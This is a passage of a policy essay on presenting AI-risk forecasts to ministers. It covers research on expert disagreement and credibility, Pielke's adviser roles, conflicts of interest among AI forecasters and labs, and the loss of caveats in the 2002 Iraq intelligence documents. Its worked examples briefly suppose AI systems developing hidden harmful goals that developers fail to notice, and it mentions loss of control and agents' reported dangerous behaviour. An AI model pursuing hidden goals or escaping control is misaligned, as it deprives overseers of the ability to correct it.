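Van der Bles and colleagues also tested 1,531 readers of a live BBC News story about unemployment. Adding a range made the rate seem slightly more uncertain but had no measurable effect on trust. But those readers already trusted the statisticians, rating them above 5 out of 7, and AI forecasters can't assume the same trust. Kerr and colleagues also cite a COVID-19 study in which people who saw a range for future deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally.

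### Contradicting each other

In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion*, the psychologist Michael Smithson (1999) found that people generally preferred two sources who agreed on something vague to two who were precise but contradicted each other, even when the information was equivalent. Participants also considered the contradictory sources less credible. Smithson suggests that contradiction makes people suspect the sources and forces them to disagree with at least one.

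In the first experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty* (Zhu, Shou and colleagues, 2025), 100 British and American adults read what two bloggers thought about a medicine, a gamble, a share and some headphones. Either both bloggers gave a 30–70% chance of a good result, or one said 30% and the other 70%. The bloggers' average credibility rating was 41 out of 100 when they agreed and 24 when they disagreed.

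The researchers also measured what known chance of success each person considered as good as the uncertain option. It averaged 45% when the bloggers agreed and 38% when they disagreed. The midpoint of the information was 50% in both cases, so vagueness lowered the average by about 5 percentage points and disagreement lowered it by about 7 more.

Credentials help, but they don't remove the penalty for disagreeing. In a second experiment with 195 people, some participants learned that both sources were doctors.

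| Credibility out of 100 | Sources agree on a range | Sources disagree |
|---|---|---|
| No occupation given | 49 | 38 |
| Both are doctors | 62 | 51 |

The doctors started higher and lost the same 11 points. Zhu and colleagues then found that credibility recovered fully if people learned that the sources were doctors after seeing them disagree. But that result compares disagreeing doctors with agreeing strangers, so it overstates how much credentials help. Not everyone penalized disagreement, since 36% of people in the second experiment rated the disagreeing sources at least as credible as the agreeing ones.

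Asking people to choose between conflicting and vague information may exaggerate their aversion to conflict. In the gambling experiments in *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people strongly avoided conflicting information when the alternative was an equivalent vague option, but treated conflict and vagueness alike when the alternative was a smaller, certain payment. Ministers usually see only one version of a forecast, so they may be less averse to disagreement than these experiments suggest. However, participants in Zhu and colleagues' first experiment also saw only one version and still reacted badly to disagreement.

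*How to Communicate Uncertainty Without Losing Credibility* (Gustafson and Goldberg, 2024) concludes from dozens of experiments that disclosing uncertainty rarely does harm unless the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. Even then, the harm depends on the stakes. Scientists who disagreed about toxic sludge lost credibility, while those who disagreed about restoring wolf populations did not. Because the stakes of human extinction are high, experts who disagree about it would presumably lose credibility too.

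### How insurers react

Insurers are a better guide to professional behaviour because they regularly act on other people's probability estimates. In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) found that 78 French actuaries charged more for a risk when experts disagreed about its probability than when the experts agreed on an imprecise estimate.

The American follow-up had a less clear result. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurers to price cover against floods, hurricanes and house fires, each of which would cause $100,000 in claims. Two risk-modelling firms either agreed on a 1% yearly chance, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or split, with one saying 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, average premiums were 25% higher for the range and 30% higher for the split. The difference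 between 25% and 30% was too small to distinguish from chance.

Averaging may explain some of the increase. The ordinary mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, which raises the expected loss by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this, but they subtracted $1,125 instead of $1,250. Median premiums rose by at least 50%, so averaging probably isn't the whole explanation.

The effect of disagreement on the insurers' opinions of the modelling firms depended on the hazard. For house fires, 58% agreed that both firms "did their work very well" when the firms gave the same 1% estimate, but only 20% agreed when the firms' estimates differed. For floods and hurricanes, disagreement did not reliably change that answer. Insurers have long records of house fires, so they probably expected competent experts to agree about them. If so, before showing a minister the numbers, an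 adviser should explain that AI forecasters disagree because there are few past cases and no tested theory. Otherwise the minister may take the disagreement as a sign of incompetence.

### Trust, belief and action

In the house-fire case, insurers had a lower opinion of firms that disagreed, yet charged 8% less than when the firms agreed on a range. Distrusting the firms didn't make the insurers more cautious, so a study that measures only trust can't show how people will act.

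Smithson similarly found that people sometimes preferred disagreement even though they rated the disagreeing sources as less credible. When the possible outcome was bad, people were almost evenly divided between preferring vagueness and preferring disagreement, but when a bad outcome was likely they preferred disagreement, perhaps because they liked having one expert who thought things would be fine. Officials may therefore welcome disagreement over AI catastrophe while finding the experts less credible.

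According to *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, people tend to make more pessimistic best estimates when sources conflict than when sources are vague, possibly because they feel they must choose one estimate and think the worst is the prudent choice. A minister who hears risk estimates of 10% and 40% might then plan for 40%.

Research on environmental policy suggests the opposite. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment in which even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for action. In a national American survey, McCright (2013) found that people who perceived more scientific agreement on global warming were more supportive of climate policy. That is only a correlation, and political orientation influenced how much agreement people perceived.

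Insurers and voters may react differently to expert disagreement because they have different ideas of the safe choice. An unsure insurer can charge more, and a voter unsure about an environmental rule can keep things as they are. Both reactions are plausible for AI. An official who worries mainly about dangerous systems might treat a split among experts as a reason to regulate, while one who worries mainly about harming an industry might treat the same split as a reason to wait.

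Confident experts can also have too much influence. Baillon et al. (2012) found that when beliefs conflict, people give extra weight to sources who express certainty. If one AI expert says "1%" and another says "between 10% and 60%", policymakers may give the 1% more weight because it sounds more certain. An adviser should ask both experts for forecasts in the same format, such as a best estimate and an 80% interval.

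None of these experiments recruited policymakers or showed anyone an AI forecast. The most recent, by Zhu and colleagues, recruited members of the public and used fictional bloggers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examines whether trust and perceived risk predict Americans' support for slowing AI development, but it uses a 2023 survey and doesn't test what happens when people learn that experts disagree. We can therefore only guess how a minister would react to experts disagreeing about AI risk.

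### One message or an open split

The case for a single agreed message is strongest in an emergency. Gustafson and Goldberg think people in the path of a hurricane need consistent information and recommendations from scientists and officials. Kerr and colleagues mention a common worry that political opponents will use any admitted doubt to attack the experts or the policy. A legislator who already opposes AI regulation could use a split among experts that way.

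Experts can agree on advice without agreeing on a forecast. Hurricane forecasters publish a cone of possible paths, and people can still follow a single evacuation order. Similarly, AI experts could recommend the same safety test while disagreeing about how likely it is to reveal a problem.

The main argument against hiding disagreement among experts is that being found out would damage trust more than disclosing it. At a National Academy of Sciences colloquium, Manski warned that Congress could eventually stop taking official budget estimates at face value, and that maintaining trust may require expressing uncertainty. The usual example is the Iraq war. As van der Bles and colleagues recount in their 2019 review, a US Senate committee found that intelligence agencies had not adequately explained to policymakers the uncertainties behind their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. This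 example can't isolate the effect of hiding uncertainty, because the agencies were also wrong and would have lost some trust for that anyway.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that showing a split lowers experts' credibility by 12 points, about the drop in Zhu and colleagues' second experiment, and that getting caught hiding one lowers it by 30. The 30 is invented, since none of these experiments exposed a hidden disagreement. With these numbers, hiding the split protects the experts' reputation only if the chance of exposure is below 12/30, or 40%. For AI risk that chance is close to 100%, because the experts argue in public and a minister's staff can find opposing estimates in minutes.

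Being open about uncertainty may not increase trust. Kerr and colleagues found no case in which it made people trust a number or its source more, although the philosopher Onora O'Neill has suggested that it might. The better reason to report disagreement among experts is that ministers need this information to make decisions.

### How to present a split

Suppose an adviser asks 20 AI researchers for the chance that AI causes a disaster killing at least a million people by 2050. Twelve say about 1% and eight say about 40%. The adviser should report those counts first, because "experts disagree", the wording that international reports favour, is as vague as the caveats that damaged trust most. Twelve out of 20 doesn't mean a 60% chance that the lower estimate is right, though. The adviser should also say who chose the panel, since a different selection could have reversed the majority.

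The next step is to identify the question on which the two groups disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to identify the most persuasive arguments about AI safety and the main objections to them. An adviser can ask a panel for both, then check the answer with numbers. For example, the groups might seem to disagree about whether AI systems will develop harmful goals that their developers fail to notice.

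- The sceptics think this has a 2% chance. They put the risk of disaster at 40% if it happens and 0.2% if it doesn't, so their overall risk is 0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 1%.
- The worried group thinks it has an 80% chance. They put the risk at 50% if it happens and 0.2% if it doesn't, so their overall risk is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0.2%, or about 40%.

In this example, the adviser has found the question that explains the disagreement, because a sceptic who changed their mind about hidden goals would raise their forecast from 1% to nearly 40%. Real disagreements rarely have such a simple explanation, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project showed. If no single question explains the disagreement, the adviser should say so and list the two or three that matter most.

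The adviser should then describe the evidence that could change people's minds, and how far it would move their estimates. Imagine an audit that is seven times as likely to find signs of hidden goals if the problem is real as if it isn't. A positive result would raise the sceptics' 2% to 12.5% and their estimate of disaster to about 5%. The worried group's estimate would rise from 40% to 48%. The audit wouldn't settle the argument, but it could change policy, because some measures are worth taking at 5% but not at 1%.

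Finally, the minister needs to know which decisions depend on who is right. The thresholds in this table are invented too.

| Measure | Worth its cost if the risk is above | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports of AI incidents | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Licences for the largest AI models | 10% | No | Yes |
| A ban on all AI research | 60% | No | No |

Only the licences depend on the split. The adviser should check that both groups accept the thresholds, because the worried researchers might think incident reports would achieve nothing. All of this fits in one paragraph:

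> We asked 20 AI researchers, whom our department chose, to estimate the chance that AI causes a disaster killing at least a million people by 2050. Twelve said about 1% and eight said about 40%. All 20 have published research on AI safety. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems will develop harmful goals that developers fail to notice. Both groups put the risk at 40% or more if that happens and at about 0.2% if it doesn't. An audit due next June could raise the sceptics' estimate to 5%, but it won't settle the question. Compulsory incident reports are worthwhile on either view, but licences are worthwhile only on the more worried view.

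The sentences that begin with "if" may make the split easier to accept, because they give the minister something on which all 20 researchers agree, but this has not been shown. Experiments on agreed but uncertain forecasts have normally used a continuous range, and *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* reports no known study in which people were told that a probability was either one value or another.

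## Advising on options or arguing for one

An adviser who has explained where AI experts disagree may also have an opinion about what the minister should do. Roger Pielke Jr., an American scholar of science policy, devised the best-known scheme for deciding whether and how to offer that opinion. Pielke (2007) argues in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the last chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, that scientists can choose whether to get involved in politics and in what role, and that their choices affect science as well as policy.

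### Pielke's four roles

Pielke illustrates the roles with the example of a visitor who asks where to eat. The last column adds what each adviser might do for a minister who asks about AI.

| Role | For the visitor | For the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Explains what a healthy diet contains | Publishes a forecast and leaves it there |
| Science arbiter | Answers factual questions, like a hotel concierge | Answers "How likely is X by 2030?" |
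| Issue advocate | Recommends a favourite restaurant | Argues for a pause in AI development |
| Honest broker | Describes all the restaurants | Sets out a pause, licences, incident reports and no new rules, with the likely effects of each |

In *SERIES*, an online introduction to the scheme, Pielke doubts that pure scientists exist, because research grants come with expectations of relevance. He thinks honest brokers are most useful when politics is gridlocked or the subject needs highly specialized expertise. They may be unnecessary if advocacy groups together already cover all the options.

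The right role also depends on whether people want the same thing. Pielke imagines fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to live, so facts about where and when it will strike can settle what to do. If the same people have to decide whether to permit abortion in their community, no new fact will make them agree. According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Pielke leaves scientists only two roles, issue advocate and honest broker, when uncertainty is high and values are in dispute.

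Human extinction resembles Pielke's tornado example because nearly everyone wants to avoid it. But people disagree about how much freedom and prosperity to give up for a small reduction in the risk, and no forecast can settle that disagreement. The forecast also affects which of Pielke's examples seems to apply. The situation looks like a tornado to someone who expects AI to replace human researchers next year, but like an ordinary argument about regulation to someone who expects that in 2060. So an adviser deciding whether to lay out options or argue for one has to rely partly on the disputed forecast.

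Pielke considers open advocacy a "noble role" in a democracy. He objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, where experts present a political preference as if it were a scientific finding. An adviser who wants a pause might give the minister only the most alarming probabilities, and one who opposes regulation might keep repeating that the science is unsettled. Both would be pushing the minister towards a decision without recommending one.

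### Whether anyone can list options neutrally

Pielke compares honest brokers to travel websites, which show people their options and leave the choice to them. But someone has to decide which flights appear and in what order. Licences look moderate on an adviser's list that also includes a pause and incident reports, but extreme on one that runs from subsidies for faster development to licences. No adviser can list every option, and leaving one out because it is "unrealistic" is a political judgement.

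A review of Pielke's book in American Scientist (2008) broadens this criticism, arguing that even collecting and organizing information involves value judgements. It also argues that widening the choice isn't always helpful. In 1984 a British commission on embryo research narrowed the options by proposing a 14-day limit, after which experiments would be illegal, and this made a bitter dispute manageable. The review favors experts acting as honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose the limits of their knowledge.

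The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science* describes Pielke's honest broker as having no stake or stated interest in the outcome. Almost nobody who knows the most advanced AI systems well would qualify. Pielke accepts that every individual has biases, and recommends giving the job to committees with close links to policymakers. But committees can also become advocates. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* recounts that Pielke accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change of this.

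These criticisms show that advisers can't be neutral, but they can be open about what they have done. They can say who chose the options, include the current policy, and ask people on each side what is missing.

### AI 2027 and the call for a pause

AI 2027 says in its introduction that it is not a recommendation and that its goal is predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They finished the "race" ending first, then wrote the other to show a more hopeful outcome. They also offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

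The disclaimer seems sincere, but a story in which racing ends in disaster and slowing down ends better will make many readers favour slowing down. The forecasters also hoped to start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". They state that hope openly and describe their backgrounds on the same page, so this isn't stealth advocacy. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group.

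By November 2026 members of the same team were openly advocating a policy. In the opening summary of *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they now expected AI to surpass human AI researchers much sooner than they had previously, and called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies are not on track to make such an AI safe, that using an unsafe one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

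This is clearly advocacy, but the new evidence supports only part of the argument. The biggest reason for the new forecast was an estimate by METR, the AI testing organization, of how fast Anthropic is progressing. That estimate provides little evidence about whether companies can control the resulting AI. Fortune (2026) reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have suggested that more powerful models also follow users' intentions better most of the time. A minister who believed them could accept the whole forecast and still reject the pause.

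The group had already proposed a delay in July, in AI 2040, before this evidence arrived. The new forecast made the recommendation more urgent but wasn't the original reason for it. Lifland and colleagues could have helped officials by saying how late the forecast date would have to be for the group to stop recommending a pause.

### Yoshua Bengio as chair and campaigner

Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, told the United Nations briefing in July 2026 that making recommendations would "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. His co-chair, Maria Ressa, said she was not speaking as a panel chair before making one comment about what citizens should do. Bengio likewise gave his views on an international agreement as an AI researcher, rather than as the report's chair, in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview about the 2026 Safety Report.

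Bengio was less careful that September to separate his own views from those of the UN panel he co-chairs. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he called for licences for the most advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof to independent experts that a system is safe before anyone trains it. The published text mentions neither the panel nor the capacity in which he was speaking, but Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, identified him as the panel's co-chair. A diplomat could easily have thought the panel had recommended licences. Bengio could have prevented this by saying, "I co-chair the UN panel, which makes no recommendations, so these are my own views."

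Two weeks later, in an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told AI company employees that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". This is a moral position, and if he means it literally, his recommendation doesn't depend on whether the risk is 0.38% or 20%. Officials who have to weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it need to know that.

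Bengio also has an institutional interest. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that it has received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany. LawZero could benefit if the large companies faced stricter rules or lost staff, and in the letter he encourages their staff to join efforts like his. He points out that LawZero has no shareholders, and he mentions its government funding in the letter.

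In the letter, Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He calls this "motivated reasoning", and it can affect campaigners as well as researchers.

None of this shows that the co-chair's campaigning has slanted the assessments. But the UN report left out the sceptics' view of losing control of AI, and outsiders can't tell whether his opinions influenced the omission. The report also comes close to prescribing policy in places. The UN summary states, for example, that capturing AI's benefits safely "requires dedicated investments and policies to incentivize equitable access". A strictly non-prescriptive version would describe what happened in countries with and without such investments.

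### Company staff who forecast their own products

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke at a UN Security Council meeting. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity and asked countries to agree on common standards for testing. Britain's foreign secretary said governments couldn't ignore the company leaders "because they are right". The White House science adviser said worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance.

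Anthropic and OpenAI both have a great deal of money at stake. In September, Fortune reported that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Sceptics suspect that warnings of catastrophe are meant to make the products seem all-powerful. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, denied that his own warning was a "marketing stunt", according to another Fortune article (2026).

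This interest is hard to correct for because it could distort a forecast in either direction. A frightening forecast could impress investors or lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but it could also scare investors off or delay the company's next product. An official who automatically halves every company forecast could be making the distortion worse.

Advisers do better to separate the claims that outsiders can check from those they can't. Bengio told the Security Council that he understood the distrust of the companies, but that independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of their AI agents. Independent confirmation is a good answer to distrust about past incidents, but outsiders can't check an executive's estimate of a 25% chance of disaster in the same way. That estimate deserves less weight unless people without a stake reach a similar figure.

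A company's statements are more persuasive when they go against its interest. Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). His statement would have been more useful to officials if he had given a date or said what would count as solving the problems.

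Junior staff risk more by speaking out. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures on a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anonymity may protect their jobs, but it means readers can't check what a signatory works on or might gain.

People also move between the companies and the organizations that evaluate them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced that he would soon join METR and warned that humanity might not survive AI smarter than any human. He may have had no part in METR's later estimate of progress at Anthropic. Still, an adviser who cites METR as independent should mention that it recruits from the companies it evaluates, though such recruits are often the best qualified to do the work.

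### Funders and declarations of interest

Readers should also know who pays for a forecast or assessment. The Future of Life Institute, for example, sponsored the 2026 survey of national security experts. The UN panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tech Policy Press pointed out in July 2026 that the panel didn't publish the amounts, any conditions, or its members' individual interests. Germany also funds LawZero. A full declaration should include that, although it isn't evidence of influence.

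According to the UN panel's FAQ, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. Disclosure to the UN helps ministers only if they can see what was disclosed. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel has a committee review its own experts' declarations confidentially. Publishing them seems better for AI, because so many of the experts have worked for AI companies or taken their money.

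The Tech Policy Press article followed its own advice. It discloses that one of its authors sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, and an editor's note adds that the site has received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures take up only a few lines, and readers can decide whether they matter.

### Whether advocacy costs scientists credibility

Many scientists avoid advocacy because they expect people to stop trusting them. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2014 and published the results in 2017. More than 1,200 American adults read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. Eos describes six versions of the post, ranging from a recent finding about carbon dioxide to a call for a specific policy.

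Wilson's credibility fell in only one version, when he argued for building more nuclear plants, and the drop was small. It did not fall when he argued for cutting emissions from coal power plants. One of the researchers explains the main limits in an article for The Conversation. Participants never saw the interview, and a single post is easy to ignore. Wilson was also an older white man, who may have had more freedom to advocate than other scientists. None of the posts was openly partisan, and participants rated all of them as more scientific than political.

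In *Controversy matters* (2017), Beall, Myers and colleagues followed this up by giving 2,453 Americans a newspaper opinion piece by the same fictional scientist. The piece described a danger, either alone, with a mild proposal for public warnings, or with a stronger proposal for regulation. For flu, the mild proposal was signs about hand washing and the stronger one was compulsory yearly flu shots. The table shows how much each proposal changed the scientist's credibility on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone.

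| Topic | Mild proposal | Stronger proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | Not detectable | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | Not detectable | Not detectable |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | Not detectable |

Advocacy sometimes raised credibility, and the only detectable drop came from advocating compulsory flu shots, the proposal participants found most controversial. But each version had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop of less than about a quarter of a point.

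Both experiments suggest that the particular proposal matters more than the act of making one. An AI forecaster who asks for better safety testing probably risks little, but one who asks for a pause may lose credibility with officials who oppose it. This is a guess, because the participants were members of the public and Wilson made no forecasts. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, also identifies a worry about standing with other scientists, which the experiments didn't measure.

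Beall and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney. A persuasive message increased trust when people had been led to expect climate scientists to persuade, and reduced it when they expected scientists only to inform. An adviser who plans to argue for something should therefore say so at the start.

### Keeping the forecast and the recommendation apart

The adviser should begin by stating any interests a critic would want to know about. These include employers, funders, shares, public campaigns and anything the adviser would gain if the minister took the advice.

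Before anyone drafts a recommendation, the adviser should write down the forecast's event, date, probability, conditions and reasons, and send a dated copy to someone outside the team. If the probability changes while the team is discussing policy, the adviser should record why. A larger organization can have different people write the forecast and the recommendation.

The forecast and the recommendation should go in separate documents if people on both sides of the policy debate will use the forecast. In a short briefing, separate paragraphs are enough. The forecast shouldn't include words like "urgent", and the recommendation should include the forecast's probability unchanged. In a real emergency the recommendation can come first, as it would in a tornado warning.

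Finally, the adviser should say what evidence would change the forecast and what would change the recommendation, because the answers are often different. For the invented forecast that AI will do X, a briefing might read:

> One of us owns shares in an AI company, and a foundation that campaigns for AI regulation pays for our work. We fixed our forecast on 1 January 2027, before we discussed policy. If nobody deliberately slows development, there is a 50% chance that AI does X by the end of 2030. If AI fails this spring's tests on month-long projects, we will lower that to about 35%. We recommend starting to license the largest AI models now. We would still recommend this if the chance were 20%, but not if it were 5%. We would also change our minds if companies proved to independent testers that they could control such systems, even if the forecast stayed at 50%. We chose the alternatives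 to compare with licensing: compulsory incident reports, which would cost less but prevent less, and no new rules.

A minister who distrusts the foundation can ignore the third paragraph and still use the second. The thresholds also show that the spring tests won't change the recommendation, since even a bad result would leave the chance well above 20%.

The forecast assumes that no one decides to slow AI development, so an adviser who recommends slowing it should point out at the time that the forecast would no longer apply. Otherwise, if X hasn't happened by 2031, critics may treat that as proof that the forecast was wrong.

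## Fitting the caveats into a short briefing

A minister may have time for only one sentence of an adviser's careful forecast. Whoever shortens it often cuts the caveats first because the text reads well without them. Lack of space is only part of the explanation. In the best-documented case, American and British publications about Iraqi weapons in autumn 2002, some of the missing caveats were only a few words long, and the documents that omitted them ran to dozens of pages.

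### The American estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while Congress was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative assessment that American intelligence agencies write. An estimate typically takes three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks, on 1 October. It was secret and about 90 pages long. Three days later the director of central intelligence published a white paper with nearly the same "key judgments", the main conclusions listed at the start. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two documents.

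| Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that" all key aspects of Iraq's biological weapons programme are active | All key aspects are active |
| "Although we have little specific information", Iraq probably has at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500 | Iraq probably has a few hundred metric tons |
| A new drone is "probably intended" to deliver biological agents, but US Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think it probably is |
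| Iraq could deliver biological agents by bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The released copy of the white paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), is 26 pages long, so it had room for the ten words about the chemical stockpile. The official in charge had told the drafters to avoid "we" because he didn't know whose name would be on the paper, so "we judge" wasn't cut to save space. He told the committee that this was purely a matter of style, and that the heading "key judgments" made clear that the contents were assessments. But a 1998 white paper used "we" only once and still kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

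The white paper also made the disagreement between agencies look smaller. Iraq had been trying to buy aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The four agencies that weighed every kind of evidence were split two against two, and the majority came from counting two more agencies whose main job was collecting intelligence. The white paper reported only that "most intelligence specialists" held one view and "some" the other, and didn't mention that the doubters included the Department of Energy, where the government's nuclear experts worked. Officials said that naming a disagreement in public could show Iraq which cover story was believable. This is a weak excuse, because the white paper mentioned the innocent explanation anyway.

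The addition about the American homeland may have been the most misleading change. According to a passage elsewhere in the secret estimate's key judgments, Iraq would attempt attacks on the United States if it feared that an attack threatening the regime's survival was imminent or unavoidable, or possibly for revenge. The white paper included the threat but left out the condition. Members of Congress needed to know both because they were deciding whether to authorize such an attack on Iraq.

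Some caveats were lost before anyone wrote the public version. The secret key judgments stated flatly that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", although the body of the estimate was more careful. A State Department analyst told the committee that many readers never get past the key judgments. Elsewhere, analysts based one judgment on another without carrying over the uncertainty of the first. Their conclusions that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, and had stockpiled up to 500 tons of agents, rested largely on an assessment that it *may* have been moving chemical weapons.

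Even an honest admission of ignorance can mislead. The *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002) include the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." It immediately follows a passage about Iraq's efforts to hide its weapons, so readers would naturally assume the hidden part was worse. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complained that the agencies' stated doubts tended to suggest this, when the programmes might equally have been dormant. An AI forecaster who writes that "companies may have stronger systems they haven't disclosed" should also mention any reasons to think the known systems are less capable than they look.

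The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public". It also found that most of the major key judgments in the secret estimate either overstated the evidence or lacked support from it. It didn't blame the three-week deadline for the basic flaws, and it found no evidence that political pressure caused them. Putting "we judge" back would therefore have helped only a little, since "we judge that Iraq has these weapons" still sounds certain. Removing "we have little specific information" did more harm, because readers could no longer see how weak the evidence was.

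The public couldn't compare the two versions until July 2003, when the White House released excerpts from the secret one. The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints them and underlines the words left out of the public version.

### The British dossier

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, described its knowledge of Iraq's weapons in March 2002 as "sporadic and patchy", according to The Independent. On 24 September the government published a 50-page dossier worded with much more certainty. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, prints the successive texts side by side.

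In March the intelligence committee wrote that Iraq had a chemical weapons programme, "although there is very little intelligence relating to it", and "may have hidden small quantities" of agents and weapons. The dossier later stated that Iraq had a "useable" chemical and biological weapons capability and had recently produced agents. New intelligence had arrived in between, so careless editing doesn't explain the whole change. But one influential report came from a new source whom the Secret Intelligence Service described as "on trial", and the service withdrew the report in July 2003.

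An edit that shortened the dossier's most famous claim by two words also removed its caveats and changed its meaning. On 9 September the intelligence committee wrote that intelligence indicated that chemical and biological munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20-45 minutes". In the dossier, the Iraqi military were "able to deploy these weapons within 45 minutes" of a decision. "Could be" became "able to", the range became a single number, and the reference to intelligence disappeared. "Munitions" also became "weapons", which in the review's terminology includes the missiles or guns that deliver the munitions.

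The Committee of Privy Counsellors called it a "serious weakness" that the dossier did not make the limits of the intelligence clear enough. The dossier's language, and the prime minister's, may have given readers the impression of "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case" (RFE/RL, 2004). The committee also concluded that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared in that form, but it found no evidence of deliberate distortion (PBS, 2004). Iraq turned out to have no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons fit for use, and perhaps none at all.

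As in America, some of the damage came before publication. The key judgements in the intelligence committee's confidential assessment of 9 September didn't highlight how much Britain didn't know about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, so ministers who read only the first page could have missed this too.

AI forecasts pass through similar stages. The three-page summary of the International AI Safety Report, for example, leaves out the disagreement about loss of control that the report's chapter on the subject describes. Both Iraq inquiries put the long and short versions side by side and looked for missing words. As a precaution, an adviser can do the same in half an hour, before anyone acts on the short version.

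### What senior readers receive

Officials, legislators and executives usually receive a forecast in one of a few standard formats. Every organization has its own rules, so the lengths here are a rough guide.

| Format | Usual length | What comes first | Where the uncertainty usually is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item in a daily intelligence brief | A page or less | A headline | In a phrase or two of the text |
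| Key judgements | One page in Britain, several in a long American estimate | The main conclusions | In the wording of each judgement, with dissents at the end |
| Submission to a minister | About two pages, plus annexes | The decision needed, the deadline and a recommendation | In a paragraph on risks, or an annex |
| Research note for a parliament | Two to six pages | A few bullet points | In the body, as the views of different groups |
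| Board paper | Two to ten pages | The decision the board has to make | In a risk section or an appendix |

In all five, the conclusion comes first and most of the uncertainty comes later, where a busy reader may not reach it. The adviser can rarely change the template, but can usually put the probability and the condition in the opening.

In a daily brief, the probability belongs in the headline. President Bush's daily briefs on Iraq often gave no sign of uncertainty, and some of their titles were more alarming than the text beneath them. "AI could replace caseworkers by 2029" has similar problems, and "Caseworkers: 70% chance that AI matches them by end of 2029" is hardly longer. Even a well-worded brief can mislead, because when one official asks a follow-up question, the answer often goes to every reader as a new item. One person's interest in AI can then make the subject look more urgent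 to everyone else. It helps to label such an item as an answer to a question and to state whether the forecast has changed.

For a minister or a board, the probability belongs in the recommendation itself, as in "We recommend keeping the scheme, because the chance that AI can replace it in time is about 30%." Legislators' staff will copy single bullet points from a research note into speeches and emails, without any general warning at the top of the list, so each bullet needs its own date and condition.

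### From 300 words to one sentence

Suppose a government department is deciding whether to keep training people to process benefit claims, and has asked 12 forecasters about AI. The resulting forecast is 300 words long.

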